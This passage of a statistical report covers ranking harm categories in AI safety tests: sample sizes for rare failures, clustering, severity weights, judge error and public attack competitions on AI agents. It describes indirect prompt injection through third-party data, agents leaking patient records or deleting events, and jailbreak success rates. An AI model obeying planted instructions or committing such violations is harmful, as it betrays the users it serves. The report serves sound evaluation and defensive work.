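The number of available cases is a harder limit. Two goals, nine user tasks and four variants give 72 service disruption cases in the whole benchmark, and only 24 of them are set on the forum. A team could run all 288 forum cases and find which category fails most often among them, apart from chance variation between runs. The team would have to write new goals to make a claim about service disruption in general.

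Dividing the 50 cases differently would have helped only a little. A random draw gives each category cases in proportion to its number of goals in the benchmark, which is why artifact planting, with one goal, received two cases. Wright, in *Optimal tightening of the KWW joint confidence region for a ranking*, instead allocates a sample to reduce uncertainty in chosen parts of a ranking. But even with seven cases in every category and rates centred on 50%, the worst category would need a lead of about 75 percentage points to have a 90% chance of being named as the worst (own calculation, using a rough normal approximation).

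The fifty cases are more useful for questions that use all of them. Opus 4.6's failure rate is 30 percentage points higher than Opus 4.8's on the same cases, a difference of more than three standard errors even without allowing for the pairing (own calculation). Xiong and colleagues mainly use the full set, to compare attack methods on each model. The overall failure rates are still rough, with a 95% interval of 40% to 67% for Opus 4.6.

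The team can also compare broader groups of harms if it chooses the groups before seeing the results, as with the benchmark's three classes. On Opus 4.6, availability has 8 failures in 10 cases, integrity 17 in 30 and confidentiality 2 in 10. Fisher's exact test, which is standard for small counts, gives a one-sided p-value of 0.012 for availability against confidentiality. This is below the Bonferroni limit of 0.025 for three classes, so the team can rule out confidentiality as the most failure-prone class and keep the other two as candidates. On Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, all three classes remain candidates (own calculations).

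## Rare harms: failure rates of one percent or less

If a model fails on less than 1% of prompts in every category, no two categories' failure rates can differ by 10 percentage points. Some current models have failure rates about this low. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 reports results for single harmful requests in 16 policy areas and seven languages. The failure rate was 0.47% on the claude.ai website, where the system prompt (a developer's standing instructions to the model) includes safety instructions. It was 5.33% through the programming interface (API) without a system prompt.

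Figures below without a named source are this report's own calculations, made under the same assumptions as for the planned campaign. The assumption that the judge makes no mistakes matters more as failures become rarer. If 0.1% of outputs are true failures, a judge that wrongly flags 1% of safe outputs produces about ten false alarms for every real failure.

### Sample sizes at low rates

Suppose one of ten categories fails twice as often as each of the other nine. The table gives the number of prompts needed to pick it with a 5% error rate, and to name it with a 5% error rate and 90% power.

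| True rates (worst, others) | Picking, per category | Naming, per category | Naming, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 5% | 320 | 1,130 | 11,300 |
| 1%, 0.5% | 3,480 | 12,200 | 122,000 |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | 35,000 | 123,000 | 1,230,000 |

Each tenfold drop in the rates multiplies the cost by about ten. To see why, write p for the worst category's rate and rp for the others', with r below 1. At low rates 1 − p is close to 1, so the two variances are roughly p and rp, and the naming formula becomes

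n ≈ (d_α + d_β)²(1 + r)/(p(1 − r)²).

With r fixed, the variance in the numerator is proportional to p and the squared gap in the denominator is proportional to p², so n is proportional to 1/p. For r = ½ and ten categories, n is about 123/p.

Multiplying both sides by p gives the expected number of failures needed, which is about 123 in the worst category and about 61 in each of the others, whatever the rate. The rarer failures are, the more prompts a team has to run to collect that many. With 500 prompts per category, a team would expect five failures in the worst category, at a rate of 1%, and two or three in each of the others, at 0.5%. The worst category would then have the highest observed rate, without a tie, in only 40% of campaigns.

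If two categories have the same low failure rate and the same number of prompts, each failure is equally likely to come from either one. The probability that seven failures all come from the first is 1/2⁷, or 0.0078, which only just meets the one-sided limit for ten categories. A category therefore needs at least seven failures before this simple test can rule out any other category as the most failure-prone, even one with no failures.

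Running this many cases on computer-use agents is prohibitively expensive. Xiong and colleagues' figure for Claude Opus 4.8 works out to about $5 per case, so the 122,000 runs in the middle row would cost about $610,000.

Large ratios between failure rates take far fewer prompts to detect. If the worst category fails at 1% and the others at 0.1%, identifying it takes roughly 2,800 prompts per category. The two deployment settings in Anthropic's results are also easy to tell apart, because the API's failure rate is more than eleven times that of claude.ai, a difference of about 13 standard errors if the published margins are 95% intervals.

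### Differences and ratios

As failure rates fall, detecting a fixed ratio between two categories' rates takes more prompts, but detecting a fixed difference takes fewer. A difference of half a percentage point, for example, takes about 410,000 prompts per category to detect when the rates are near 50%, 144,000 when they are 10% and 9.5%, and 12,200 when they are 1% and 0.5%.

MCB gives intervals for the differences between categories' failure rates. An analyst could use the logarithms of the rates to get intervals for ratios instead, but this would not greatly reduce the number of prompts needed, because a difference of zero and a ratio of one both mean that the rates are equal. The logarithm is also undefined for a category with no observed failures.

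The choice should depend on how the model will be used. If a million harmful requests arrive in each category, failure rates of 0.1% and 0.05% mean 1,000 harmful outputs in one category and 500 in the other. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) makes the related point that large-scale use can make low-probability events eventually certain. A developer with that much traffic may care a great deal about a difference of 0.05 percentage points.

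A team with a small product may not need to detect very small differences between categories, so it can stop testing much sooner. With 2,000 prompts per category and failure rates near 0.5%, MCB's margin is about 0.54 percentage points. The true failure rate of the category with the highest observed rate is therefore at most that far below the rate of the true worst category. If a difference of that size would not change any decision, the team can pick that category and spend the rest of its budget elsewhere.

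### No failures in any category

If a category has no failures in n prompts, the exact upper limit u for its failure rate is the rate at which a clean result would have probability α:

(1 − u)ⁿ = α, so u = 1 − α^(1/n).

When none of n prompts produces a failure, the upper limit u on the failure rate at 95% confidence (α = 0.05) is close to 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is 2.996. This is the *rule of three*. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1 had no failures on 300 harmful prompts about elections, so the rule gives an upper limit of 1%. The exact figure is 0.99%.

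If none of a campaign's ten categories has any failures, every difference Dᵢ and every estimated variance is zero, so the margin is zero too. Taken literally, the MCB formula then returns an interval from 0 to 0 for each category, which would mean naming all ten as the most failure-prone and also ruling all ten out. Adding two pseudo-observations, one harmful output and one harmless, to each category of 300 prompts fixes this. Every interval then runs from −1.1 to 1.1 points, and all ten categories stay in the candidate set.

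When no category has any observed failures, no formula can rule one out as the worst. If the sample sizes are equal, the data are identical for every category, so any rule that excluded one would exclude them all, even though one of them must be the worst. Unequal sample sizes don't help. No failures in 5,000 prompts gives a much lower upper limit than no failures in 50, but both true rates may still be zero, so the larger sample doesn't rule its category out. Exact intervals can't rule out any category either, because every lower limit is zero. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that raising a lower limit above zero takes an extremely large number of samples when the true rate is small.

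If all ten categories show no failures after 300 prompts each, the team can still state with 95% confidence that every rate is below 1%. This needs no correction for testing ten categories, because if the claim were false, the worst category would have a rate of 1% or more and would show no failures at most 5% of the time. The team does need a correction if only some categories show no failures and it states a separate limit for each of those. Dividing the 5% among ten categories changes the rule of three from 3/n to 5.3/n, which gives a limit of about 1.8% for 300 prompts.

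A category with no observed failures may still be the most failure-prone. On claude.ai, Fable 5.1's observed failure rate was 0.57% for requests related to disordered eating and zero for the 300 election prompts. If the true rate for elections were also 0.57%, 300 prompts would still produce no failures 18% of the time, so elections can't be ruled out as the most failure-prone category.

### What a clean result shows about one category

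Kaur studies how much a clean result should change a reader's mind about a single category. The calculation compares two hypotheses: the failure rate is p, or it is some fraction r of p. After n prompts without a failure, the likelihood ratio is

((1 − p)/(1 − rp))ⁿ.

A ratio near 1 is weak evidence because the result was almost equally likely under both hypotheses. Kaur takes r = ½ and n = 520, the size of AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests. For rates of 1% and 0.5%, a clean result shifts the odds towards the lower rate by a factor of almost 14. For rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, the likelihood ratio is 0.77, so the odds barely shift.

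The sample size needed for a given shift again grows as 1/p. A tenfold shift takes 458 prompts at a rate of 1%, 4,602 at 0.1% and 46,049 at 0.01%. If 100,000 prompts is the most that anyone can run, even a twofold shift cannot be achieved below a rate of about 0.0014%. Kaur argues that for such harms developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and rely on other kinds of evidence. This limit applies to fixed sets of roughly independent prompts. A procedure that elicits harm from nearly every unsafe model and almost no safe one could reach the same standard with a few repetitions.

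If a model has no failures on 520 prompts, the upper limit on its failure rate is 0.57%, or one in 174. But a model with a true failure rate of 0.1% would get that result 59% of the time.

Kaur also audits eight evaluation suites, the largest with 2,100 prompts. At a failure rate of 1%, seven of the eight are large enough to keep the chance of finding no failures below 5%, which takes 299 prompts. At 0.1% this takes almost 3,000 prompts, and none of the suites is large enough. The suites do worse at comparing two models. Their power to detect a fall from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59%, and 80% power would take about 3,680 prompts per model. The audit compares the suites only by size, since Kaur assumes the same failure rates for all of them. Two of the eight don't measure harmful outputs, since one measures excessive refusals and the other is a multiple-choice test.

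Certifying that a category's failure rate is below some threshold doesn't show which of several categories is the worst. If ten categories each had no failures in 520 prompts, the results would support the claim that all ten rates are below 0.57%, but any of the ten could still be the worst. Ranking is closer to Kaur's comparison of two models. The naming formula gives the figure of 3,680 for two categories at 80% power, and 12,200 for ten categories at 90% power.

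### Getting more failures from fewer prompts

Harder prompts raise the failure rate, so testers need fewer of them. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that earlier safety tests had become "relatively saturated", so OpenAI now uses difficult conversations drawn from real use, built around cases that its existing models handled poorly. OpenAI warns that the resulting error rates do not represent average traffic. In a comparison of categories, one category may also come out worst simply because its prompts were chosen to be harder.

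Long conversations have a similar effect. Through the API, Fable 5.1 failed on 0.7% of single requests about suicide and self-harm but behaved inappropriately in 40% of multi-turn conversations on the subject. Anthropic grades conversations in each risk area by a separate rubric and warns that the scores "should not be compared across categories", so a team would need a common standard for failure before using MCB on such conversations.

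Testers can also sample each prompt repeatedly, but correlated outputs carry less information than independent ones. In one of Kaur's examples, taking 25 outputs per prompt, with a correlation of 0.1 between them, gives a design effect of 3.4. Identifying a category with a 1% failure rate as the worst, when the others fail 0.5% of the time, would then take about 41,000 outputs per category, from about 1,660 prompts.

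*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) uses a more efficient method, importance sampling, for prompts on which harmful outputs may appear only after 10,000 or more attempts. The team samples from an altered model that produces harmful outputs more often, then weights each output by how likely the original model was to produce it. This gives a precise estimate of the failure probability for each prompt tested, but it doesn't reduce the uncertainty about prompts the team never wrote. If a category's 1% rate comes from one prompt in a hundred that nearly always fails, the team still needs many prompts to find it.

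### Severity

The category that fails most often may do the least harm. *Beyond Attack-Success Rate* (Owiredu-Ashley, 2026) grades the actions of AI agents on seven levels, according to whether an action was reversible, affected another party or expanded the agent's privileges. One defence had an attack success rate of zero but allowed a leak to another party through a tool it did not filter.

MCB can account for severity, because Hsu developed it to compare means in general. The judge scores each harmful output by severity and each harmless output as zero, and the analyst compares the categories' mean scores instead of their failure rates. In the following example, every failure within a category is equally severe.

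| | Category A | Category B |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 20% | 1% |
| Severity of a failure | 1 | 50 |
| Mean severity per prompt | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Variance per prompt | 0.16 | 24.75 |

B does two and a half times as much harm per prompt as A, although A fails twenty times as often. Multiplying an outcome by a severity s multiplies its variance by s², so B's variance is s²p(1 − p) = 2,500 × 0.0099, about 155 times A's. If severity also varies within a category, with mean m and standard deviation v among the harmful outputs, the variance is p(m² + v²) − p²m², which is pv² more than if every harmful output had severity m.

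Suppose the team runs 500 prompts in each category and gets 100 failures in A and 5 in B. A's failure rate is 19 points higher, far more than the 3-point margin for two categories, so the team can name A as the most failure-prone. B's mean severity is 0.30 higher, but the margin is 1.645 × √(24.91/500), or 0.37, so both categories remain candidates on that measure. One more failure in B would raise its mean severity by 0.10, which is half of A's mean severity.

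With a 5% error rate and 90% power, identifying A as the category with the highest failure rate takes roughly 40 prompts per category, while identifying B as the category with the highest mean severity takes about 2,370. In a campaign with ten categories, nine of them like A, averaging the variances would make the margin less than half the required size. Using separate standard errors avoids this. The critical value is then the one for independent comparisons, 2.53, because the category with the highest mean severity may not have the largest variance. With this method, identifying B takes about 6,000 prompts per category.

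The result also depends on who sets the weights, and published weights are mostly conventions. Dimino, Sarmah and Pasquali (2026), in *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services*, assign ⅓, ⅔ and 1 to low, medium and high severity. *SecCodeBench-V2 Technical Report* (2026), which scores the security of code written by models, uses 1, 2 and 4 for medium, high and critical. The most severe failures count three or four times as much as the least severe. A would remain the worst category on either scale, because B overtakes it only if B's failures are more than 20 times as severe as A's.

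Even mild severity weights can change a ranking when the scores are close. Dimino and colleagues found that, after five rounds of attack, the models Nemotron-3-Nano and Qwen3-30B had failure rates of 95.9% and 80.1%, yet Qwen had the slightly worse risk-adjusted score. Severity may not be the only reason, because the score also rewards safe alternative answers and penalizes disagreement among the judges.

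MCB's error rate covers only chance variation in the outputs, so more prompts can't correct a badly chosen severity weight. A team can avoid relying on a single weight by reporting the severity ratio at which categories A and B change order. In the campaign with 500 prompts per category, the estimated ratio is 20. Taking A's rate as known, the exact 95% interval for B's rate puts the ratio between about 9 and 62. Choosing B is fairly safe if experts agree that its failures are at least 100 times as severe as A's, but not if they can only say "somewhere between 10 and 50 times".

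Another problem is that levels like Owiredu-Ashley's rank actions by severity without measuring how much worse one level is than another. Averaging the level numbers would treat a level-6 action as exactly six times as bad as a level-1 action. The team can instead count only outputs at or above a chosen level as failures and compare those rates. This requires no weights, but severe failures are usually the rarest, and the number of prompts needed is inversely proportional to their rate.

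## A public competition with 1.8 million attacks on AI agents, 2025

In March and April 2025, the security company Gray Swan and the UK government's AI Security Institute invited the public to attack AI agents for a share of $171,800 in prizes. In one month, almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and succeeded more than 62,000 times. Zou, Lin and colleagues (2025) report the results in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so the failure rates are mainly of historical interest, but the data are still a useful example of what can and can't be learned from a very large sample.

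In each of the 44 scenarios, an agent had a job, simulated tools and rules, and participants tried to cause one particular violation. For example, a medical clerk's assistant must not reveal another patient's records, and a calendar assistant must not delete all of the user's events. The organisers sorted the violations into four categories. They also distinguished direct attacks, in which the participant talks to the agent, from indirect attacks, in which the participant plants instructions in third-party data that the agent reads, such as an event listing or a résumé.

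The table gives successes as a percentage of user sessions.

| Type of violation | Both routes together | Indirect attacks | Direct attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality breaches | 17.1% | 29.8% | 7.8% |
| Prohibited actions | 15.9% | 36.8% | 4.2% |
| Prohibited content | 8.9% | 15.9% | 4.8% |
| Conflicting objectives | 7.0% | none | 7.0% |
| All four categories | 12.7% | 27.1% | 5.7% |

Overall, confidentiality breaches lead prohibited actions by 17.1% to 15.9%.

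### A lead of eight standard errors

MCB requires the number of sessions, which can be worked out from the published figures. Gray Swan (2025) lists the successes for each model, and they add up to 62,137. If these make up 12.7% of sessions, there were about 490,000 sessions. Assuming an equal split among the four categories, each had about 122,000.

If all sessions are independent, the standard error of the difference between the top two categories is 0.15 percentage points. The lead of 1.2 points is then eight standard errors, well above the 2.06 that MCB requires for four categories. MCB would therefore identify confidentiality breaches as the worst category and rule out the other three (own calculation).

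Assuming an equal split of sessions has little effect on the result. If the totals in the table weight every session equally, confidentiality breaches had roughly 24% of the sessions and prohibited actions roughly 30%, and the lead is still about eight standard errors (own calculation). The result depends far more on the assumption of independence.

### Sessions by the same participant

Some participants are much better attackers than others, so two sessions by the same person are more likely to have the same outcome than two sessions by different people. Survey statisticians correct for this similarity with the design effect, the factor by which it increases the variance of an estimate compared with independent observations.

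Suppose each participant contributes m sessions, and the outcomes of any two of them have correlation ρ. The variance of the participant's total number of successes is the sum of m variances, each σ², and m(m − 1) covariances, each ρσ². That makes mσ²(1 + (m − 1)ρ), whereas m independent sessions would give mσ². The design effect is therefore

1 + (m − 1)ρ.

*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) uses the same correction for texts by the same author. Anglin explains that ρ is the share of total variance that comes from differences between people, and that the standard error grows by a factor of the square root of the design effect.

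With 122,000 sessions per category and 2,000 participants, m is about 60. The table shows how the lead of confidentiality breaches changes with ρ. Its second column gives the standard deviation of participants' personal success rates that each ρ implies when the average is 17% (own calculations).

| ρ | Spread of personal success rates | Design effect | Lead in standard errors | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
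| 0 | none | 1 | 8.0 | named |
| 0.05 | 8 points | 3.95 | 4.0 | named |
| 0.3 | 21 points | 18.7 | 1.8 | two candidates |

The lead is no longer large enough once ρ reaches about 0.24. Kaur applies a stricter rule, counting a tester's whole campaign as a single trial if the tester adapts each attempt to the outcome of the last. This is roughly equivalent to setting ρ to 1, which would reduce the lead to about one standard error.

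The formula also assumes that all participants contribute equally. Anglin notes that the average cluster size is a reasonable substitute when sizes vary, but in public competitions they vary widely. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a follow-up competition in which the top 50 of 464 participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. The 2025 competition shows signs of a similar concentration. The top ten participants on Gray Swan's leaderboard had 8,955 successes between them, 14% of the total.

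When cluster sizes vary this much, m should be the average size weighted by sessions, Σm²/Σm, because most sessions come from the busiest participants. With the concentration found in the follow-up, this weighted average is at least seven times the ordinary one. If that ratio also held in 2025, m would be about 430 instead of 60, and a ρ of 0.05 would reduce the lead to 1.7 standard errors (own calculation). MCB would then keep both categories as candidates.

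But participants could attack several categories, and someone who is good at attacking all of them raises all the rates together. This makes a difference between the rates easier to detect, as does sending the same requests to several deployment settings. *Who Gets Named* (2026), a study of which people language models mention in their answers, therefore applies the design effect to comparisons between groups of prompts but not to comparisons between models, which all answered the same prompts.

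If every participant divides their sessions equally among the categories, the design effect for a difference becomes

1 + (m − 1)ρ − mρ′,

where ρ′ is the correlation between outcomes of the same participant in different categories (own derivation). With ρ = 0.3 and ρ′ = 0.2, it falls from 18.7 to 6.7, and the lead is 3.1 standard errors, enough to name confidentiality breaches again. Only similarity *within* a category, beyond a participant's general skill, makes the comparison less certain. The organisers could estimate both correlations from the session records, but the published rates are not enough to do so.

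### The order reverses with the route

Even if the participants' similarity is harmless and confidentiality breaches do have the highest overall rate, they are the worst category only among direct attacks, where their rate is 7.8% and prohibited actions have the lowest rate, 4.2%. Among indirect attacks, prohibited actions have a higher rate than confidentiality breaches, 36.8% compared with 29.8%.

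A category's overall rate therefore depends on how many of its sessions were indirect. If the totals weight sessions equally, the indirect share s of the confidentiality sessions solves

7.8(1 − s) + 29.8s = 17.1,

which gives 42%. The same calculation for prohibited actions gives 36%. Confidentiality breaches had a larger share of the more successful kind of attack, and this affects the ranking. The next table shows both rates when the two categories have the same indirect share (own calculations).

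| Indirect share in both categories | Confidentiality breaches | Prohibited actions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.8% | 4.2% |
| 25% | 13.3% | 12.4% |
| 34% | 15.3% | 15.3% |
| 50% | 18.8% | 20.5% |
| 100% | 29.8% | 36.8% |

If both categories had the same share, prohibited actions would lead whenever that share was above about 34%. They would lead slightly at 36%, their actual share. At the competition's overall share of about 33%, confidentiality breaches would lead by only 0.1 points.

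Zou and colleagues call the figures averages but don't state the weights. The session weighting is therefore an inference, but a plausible one, because a plain average over scenarios could equal the 17.1% total only if at least 19 of the 44 scenarios concerned confidentiality (own calculation).

The conflicting objectives category can't be compared with the others at a common share of indirect attacks, because it had no indirect scenarios. It has the lowest overall rate, 7.0%, but the second-highest rate among direct attacks. Its last place may reflect how the organisers built the category more than how well the agents resisted.

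More sessions would not resolve any of this. If sessions were independent and, as before, split equally, prohibited actions would lead by 23 standard errors under indirect attacks, and confidentiality breaches would lead conflicting objectives by six under direct attacks (own calculations). MCB would identify a different worst category for each type of attack, and both results could be correct.

### Fixed and sampled scenarios

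The calculations so far treat the scenarios as fixed. This is appropriate for a claim about these 44 scenarios, since the observed rates would approach the true ones with enough independent sessions. But a company reading the results probably wants to know about agents it might deploy, and for that purpose the 44 scenarios are a small sample of the possible ones. Anglin draws the same distinction for collections of text, where an analyst has to decide whether the available texts are all that the classifier will ever handle or a sample from a larger population.

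If the scenarios are a sample, sessions in the same scenario form a cluster, just as sessions by the same participant do. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends correcting for such clusters in language-model tests, such as several questions about one passage in a reading test. In the extreme case where all the answers in a cluster agree, the cluster counts as a single observation.

The 44 scenarios average about eleven per category. If the true failure rates of the scenarios within a category have standard deviation τ, the standard error of the category's rate can't fall much below τ/√11, however many sessions the participants run. A lead of 1.2 points would be large enough for MCB to identify the most failure-prone category only if τ were less than about 1.4 points (own calculation).

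The difference between the routes alone shows that τ is far larger. Each of the five example scenarios that Zou and colleagues give has one fixed route, so a scenario is either direct or indirect. Among prohibited actions, direct scenarios have an average rate of 4.2% and indirect scenarios 36.8%. Even if all scenarios with the same route had identical rates, the difference between routes would make τ about 16 points for prohibited actions and 11 for confidentiality breaches. The standard error of the difference between the two categories is then at least 5.7 points, and the lead that looked like eight standard errors is only 0.2 of one (own calculation, using session shares as a stand-in for scenario shares).

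MCB might not rule out prohibited content either. Prohibited content trails confidentiality breaches by 8.2 points, which is at most 2.2 standard errors. With 44 scenarios, a version of MCB that estimates τ from the data needs a gap of about 2.13 standard errors to rule a category out. A little variation among scenarios with the same route would therefore keep prohibited content in the candidate set.

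A further problem is that the usual formulas tend to underestimate the standard error when there are few clusters. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a rule of thumb that about 50 clusters are needed. It reports that with 11 to 20 clusters, tests meant to give false positives 5% of the time give them 8% to 12% of the time.

Identifying the most failure-prone category when its true lead is only 1.2 points, with a 5% error rate and 90% power, would take at least 3,600 scenarios *per category* if the variation is as large as the routes imply (own calculation). Making a hundred times as many attempts on the same 44 scenarios would not make that identification any more achievable.

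It is generous to assume random sampling, because the organisers wrote the scenarios by hand and had no list of all possible deployments to draw from. The standard error accounts for random variation in which scenarios are chosen, but not for any tendency to write easier scenarios in one category than in another.

The evidence for a difference between the direct and indirect routes is much stronger. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. If about 14 of the 44 scenarios were indirect, as estimated from the session shares, and success rates among scenarios with the same route had a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, the difference would still be 3.3 standard errors (own calculation). The indirect rate is also at least three times the direct rate in every category that had both. A developer deciding what to fix first would have better evidence for starting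 with attacks through third-party data than with either of the two leading categories.

The follow-up competition compares deployment settings, and its results need the same caution. Dziemian and colleagues tested 13 newer models, but these have also been superseded. Agents that use tools such as email or shopping systems failed on 4.82% of attempts, computer-use agents on 3.13% and coding agents on 2.51%. The 95% interval for tool use, 4.68% to 4.96%, is about as narrow as it would be if attempts were independent. But the organisers wrote 18 scenarios for tool use and only 8 for computer use. If those scenarios are a sample of possible scenarios, tool use can be named the worst setting only if the true failure rates of scenarios have a standard deviation below about 2 percentage points (own calculation).

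The three settings did not involve the same models, because three of the 13 could not process images and so could not be tested on computer use. Dziemian and colleagues write that tool use was the most vulnerable setting for every model except Claude Opus 4.5. But they also report that Gemini 2.5 Pro failed on 16.2% of computer-use attempts and 8.9% of tool-use attempts, so there were at least two exceptions.

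### Attempts, sessions and submissions

The failure rate depends heavily on whether successful attacks are divided by chats or by sessions. Gray Swan's summary of the 2025 competition uses chats, which gives an overall rate of 3.5% and a range from 1.47% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning to 6.49% for Llama 3.3 70B. The 12.7% rate in the later paper is per session, and there were nearly four chats for every session (own calculations from the published counts).

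Dziemian and colleagues also divide by chats, and their rates range from 0.5% to 8.5%. The overall rate per chat was 3.5% in the first competition and 3.2% in the second, so comparing their rates with 12.7% would exaggerate how much safer agents became in a year. Even the per-chat comparison is rough, because the second competition used different scenarios and usually required the agent to hide the attack from the user as well as carry it out.

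The choice of denominator can also change which category is worst. Suppose a confidentiality session took four attempts on average and a prohibited-action session took three, with at most one success per session. The session rates of 17.1% and 15.9% would become 4.3% and 5.3% per attempt, so prohibited actions would be worst. If the measure is whether participants *ever* succeeded, no category is worst, because Zou and colleagues report successful attacks on every model in every scenario.

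A public challenge at the hacker convention DEF CON in 2023 used a third denominator. According to the organisers' slides, *Generative Red Team Challenge*, 2,244 people worked on 21 challenges, such as getting a chatbot to reveal a hidden credit card number or make a mistake in arithmetic. Participants submitted a conversation for grading once they believed they had succeeded. They had 17,469 conversations and made 6,384 submissions, of which 2,702 were accepted. The success rate was therefore 42% of submissions but 15% of conversations. The slides give the acceptance rate as 45.39%, which doesn't match these counts.

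ITPro Today reports acceptance rates of 76% for faulty maths, 61% for geographic misinformation, 45% for legal misinformation and 20% for excusing human rights violations. It concludes that participants found faulty maths easiest to produce. That may be true, but we can't tell from acceptance rates, because they leave out every conversation a participant gave up on. They also partly measure how well participants recognise a success, and a wrong sum is easier to recognise than an invented law.

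Multiplying the acceptance rate by the share of conversations submitted gives a success rate per conversation. Legal misinformation would overtake faulty maths on this measure if participants submitted legal conversations at least 1.7 times as often as maths ones. On average they submitted 37% of conversations, so a difference of that size is quite possible (own calculations). Applying MCB to the submissions would control the chance of error when comparing acceptance rates, but a developer needs to compare success rates per conversation.

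### Defining the failure rate before the test

Kaur argues that a harm rate depends not only on the model but also on how testers elicit the harm, how they score it, what threat they have in mind and how they sample. A team therefore has to settle these matters before "the worst category" has a definite meaning. For an agent, the team might define a category's failure rate as the probability that a tester from a given pool, in one session of at most five attempts, produces a violation in a scenario drawn from a given population, with half of the scenarios indirect. The team also has to fix the model, or the weight of each model if there are several, and the judging rule, which varied by scenario in the 2025 competition. Some scenarios used a program that checked the agent's tool calls, others used the majority verdict of three language models, and some used both.

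The share of indirect attacks should depend on the product, so two developers can correctly find different worst categories in the same table. An assistant that reads email from strangers is constantly open to indirect attacks, so its developer might give them most of the weight, and prohibited actions would have the highest rate. For a chatbot that reads no outside data, the weight is zero, and confidentiality breaches would have the highest rate.

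Fixing the mix of routes also reduces the number of scenarios needed. Suppose scenarios with the same route have failure rates with a standard deviation of 15 points, and the routes differ as much as they did in 2025. A team that leaves the mix to chance then needs about 117 scenarios per category to detect a 10-point gap among four categories with a 5% error rate and 90% power. If exactly half of each category's scenarios are indirect, it needs about 65 (own calculation, assuming enough sessions per scenario to make other noise negligible). Asking every participant to spend the same number of sessions on each category would also help, because differences in participants' general skill would cancel out.

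## Eight ways of judging the same outputs, 2026

The sample sizes given so far are for a judge that makes no mistakes. Wan and colleagues found in November 2026 that two judges given the same outputs can reach opposite conclusions about which model is safer. They sent 520 harmful requests to two older models, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, using two attacks. They then gave the same 2,080 responses to each of eight judges used in the 76 papers they had reviewed. For one of the attacks, the first author also labeled all 1,040 responses by hand under a written criterion, without seeing the other verdicts.

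In the hand labels, 48 responses (4.6%) are harmful. The table compares each judge with those labels. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful responses that a judge labels harmful, and *specificity* is the share of harmless responses that it labels harmless. Both were calculated for this report from the published counts.

| Judge | Failure rate | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of refusal phrases | 6.5% | 85% | 97.3% |
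| Llama Guard 3 | 6.3% | 94% | 98.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 3.2% | 56% | 99.4% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 5.6% | 27% | 95.5% |
| GPT-4o, scale, no criteria | 4.6% | 67% | 98.4% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, no criteria | 4.8% | 79% | 98.8% |
| GPT-4o, scale, with criteria | 6.3% | 85% | 97.6% |
| GPT-4o, yes or no, with criteria | 4.5% | 81% | 99.2% |

The fifth judge in the table matches the human-judged failure rate exactly, but only because its 16 missed harms and 16 false alarms cancel out. All eight judges agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 harmful responses. One GPT-4o judge scored harm from 1 to 5, and raising its cutoff from 3 to 5 lowered the failure rate from 4.6% to 1.3%.

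The two models had similar failure rates according to the hand labels, 4.2% for Llama-2 and 5.0% for Llama-3. The HarmBench classifier made Llama-3 look more robust, with rates of 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation made Llama-3 look less robust, with rates of 3.5% and 7.7%, and this difference remained significant after a correction for multiple tests. These discrepancies arose because each judge's accuracy depended on the model. The classifier found 77% of the harmful responses from Llama-2 but only 38% from Llama-3. OpenAI Moderation's specificity was 97.8% on Llama-2 and 93.1% on Llama-3 (own calculations).

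The errors were also concentrated in particular subjects. Of the 16 harmful Llama-3 responses that the classifier missed, 14 were answers to misinformation requests. OpenAI Moderation has no category for misinformation and often flagged refusals because they mentioned bombs. A team that used it to rank categories would probably overestimate the failure rate for weapons and underestimate the rate for misinformation.

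The choice of judge is less likely to change which attack ranks higher when the difference between them is large. The second attack was far more successful than the first according to all eight judges, although the gap ranged from 58 to 91 percentage points.

### Conditions for comparing failure rates

*Comparison requires valid measurement* gives two conditions that together justify comparing failure rates. The quantities that the rates estimate must be meaningful to compare, and the rates must measure them accurately.

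One published comparison of two attacks, 89% against 31%, fails the first condition because the 89% came from choosing the most promising of 392 responses to each request, and the 31% from a single response. Averages can have the same problem. In their October 2026 study of eight attacks on three models, Nguyen and colleagues found an average success rate of 26.8% under one judge, or 24.7% with requests sent without any attack included. They also note that weighting every request equally differs from weighting every category equally when the categories vary in size.

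The second condition can fail because of the prompts. An earlier study used 160 "harmful" prompts in 16 categories and reported its highest success rate for political activities. Chouldechova and colleagues examined the prompts and found that only one of the ten in that category clearly asked for something that OpenAI's policy prohibited. Seven were borderline and two were plainly allowed. A category like this can rank worst because the model correctly answers acceptable questions.

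It can also fail because of the judge. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, one family of attacks succeeded 96.0% of the time according to a list of refusal phrases, but 2.7% according to a language model that also checked whether the answer was specific and convincing. That family ranked first under the phrase list and last under the language model. On one of the models, 31 of 50 selected responses merely restated the request in English, which isn't a refusal but doesn't help anyone do harm. No judge was consistently the strictest. A third judge, a trained classifier, gave another attack a success rate of zero, while the language model gave it 37.3%. A fixed conversion between the judges would therefore not work.

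### How judge errors create a false worst category

For a category with true failure rate p, the judge's observed rate q is on average

q = p × sensitivity + (1 − p) × (1 − specificity).

The first term is the harmful outputs that the judge catches, and the second is the harmless ones that it wrongly flags. Suppose two categories both truly fail 10% of the time, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 in both. Its specificity is 0.99 in the first category and 0.94 in the second, perhaps because refusals in the second tend to mention dangerous things. The observed rates are then

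- 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.01 = 9.9% in the first category;
- 0.10 × 0.9 + 0.90 × 0.06 = 14.4% in the second.

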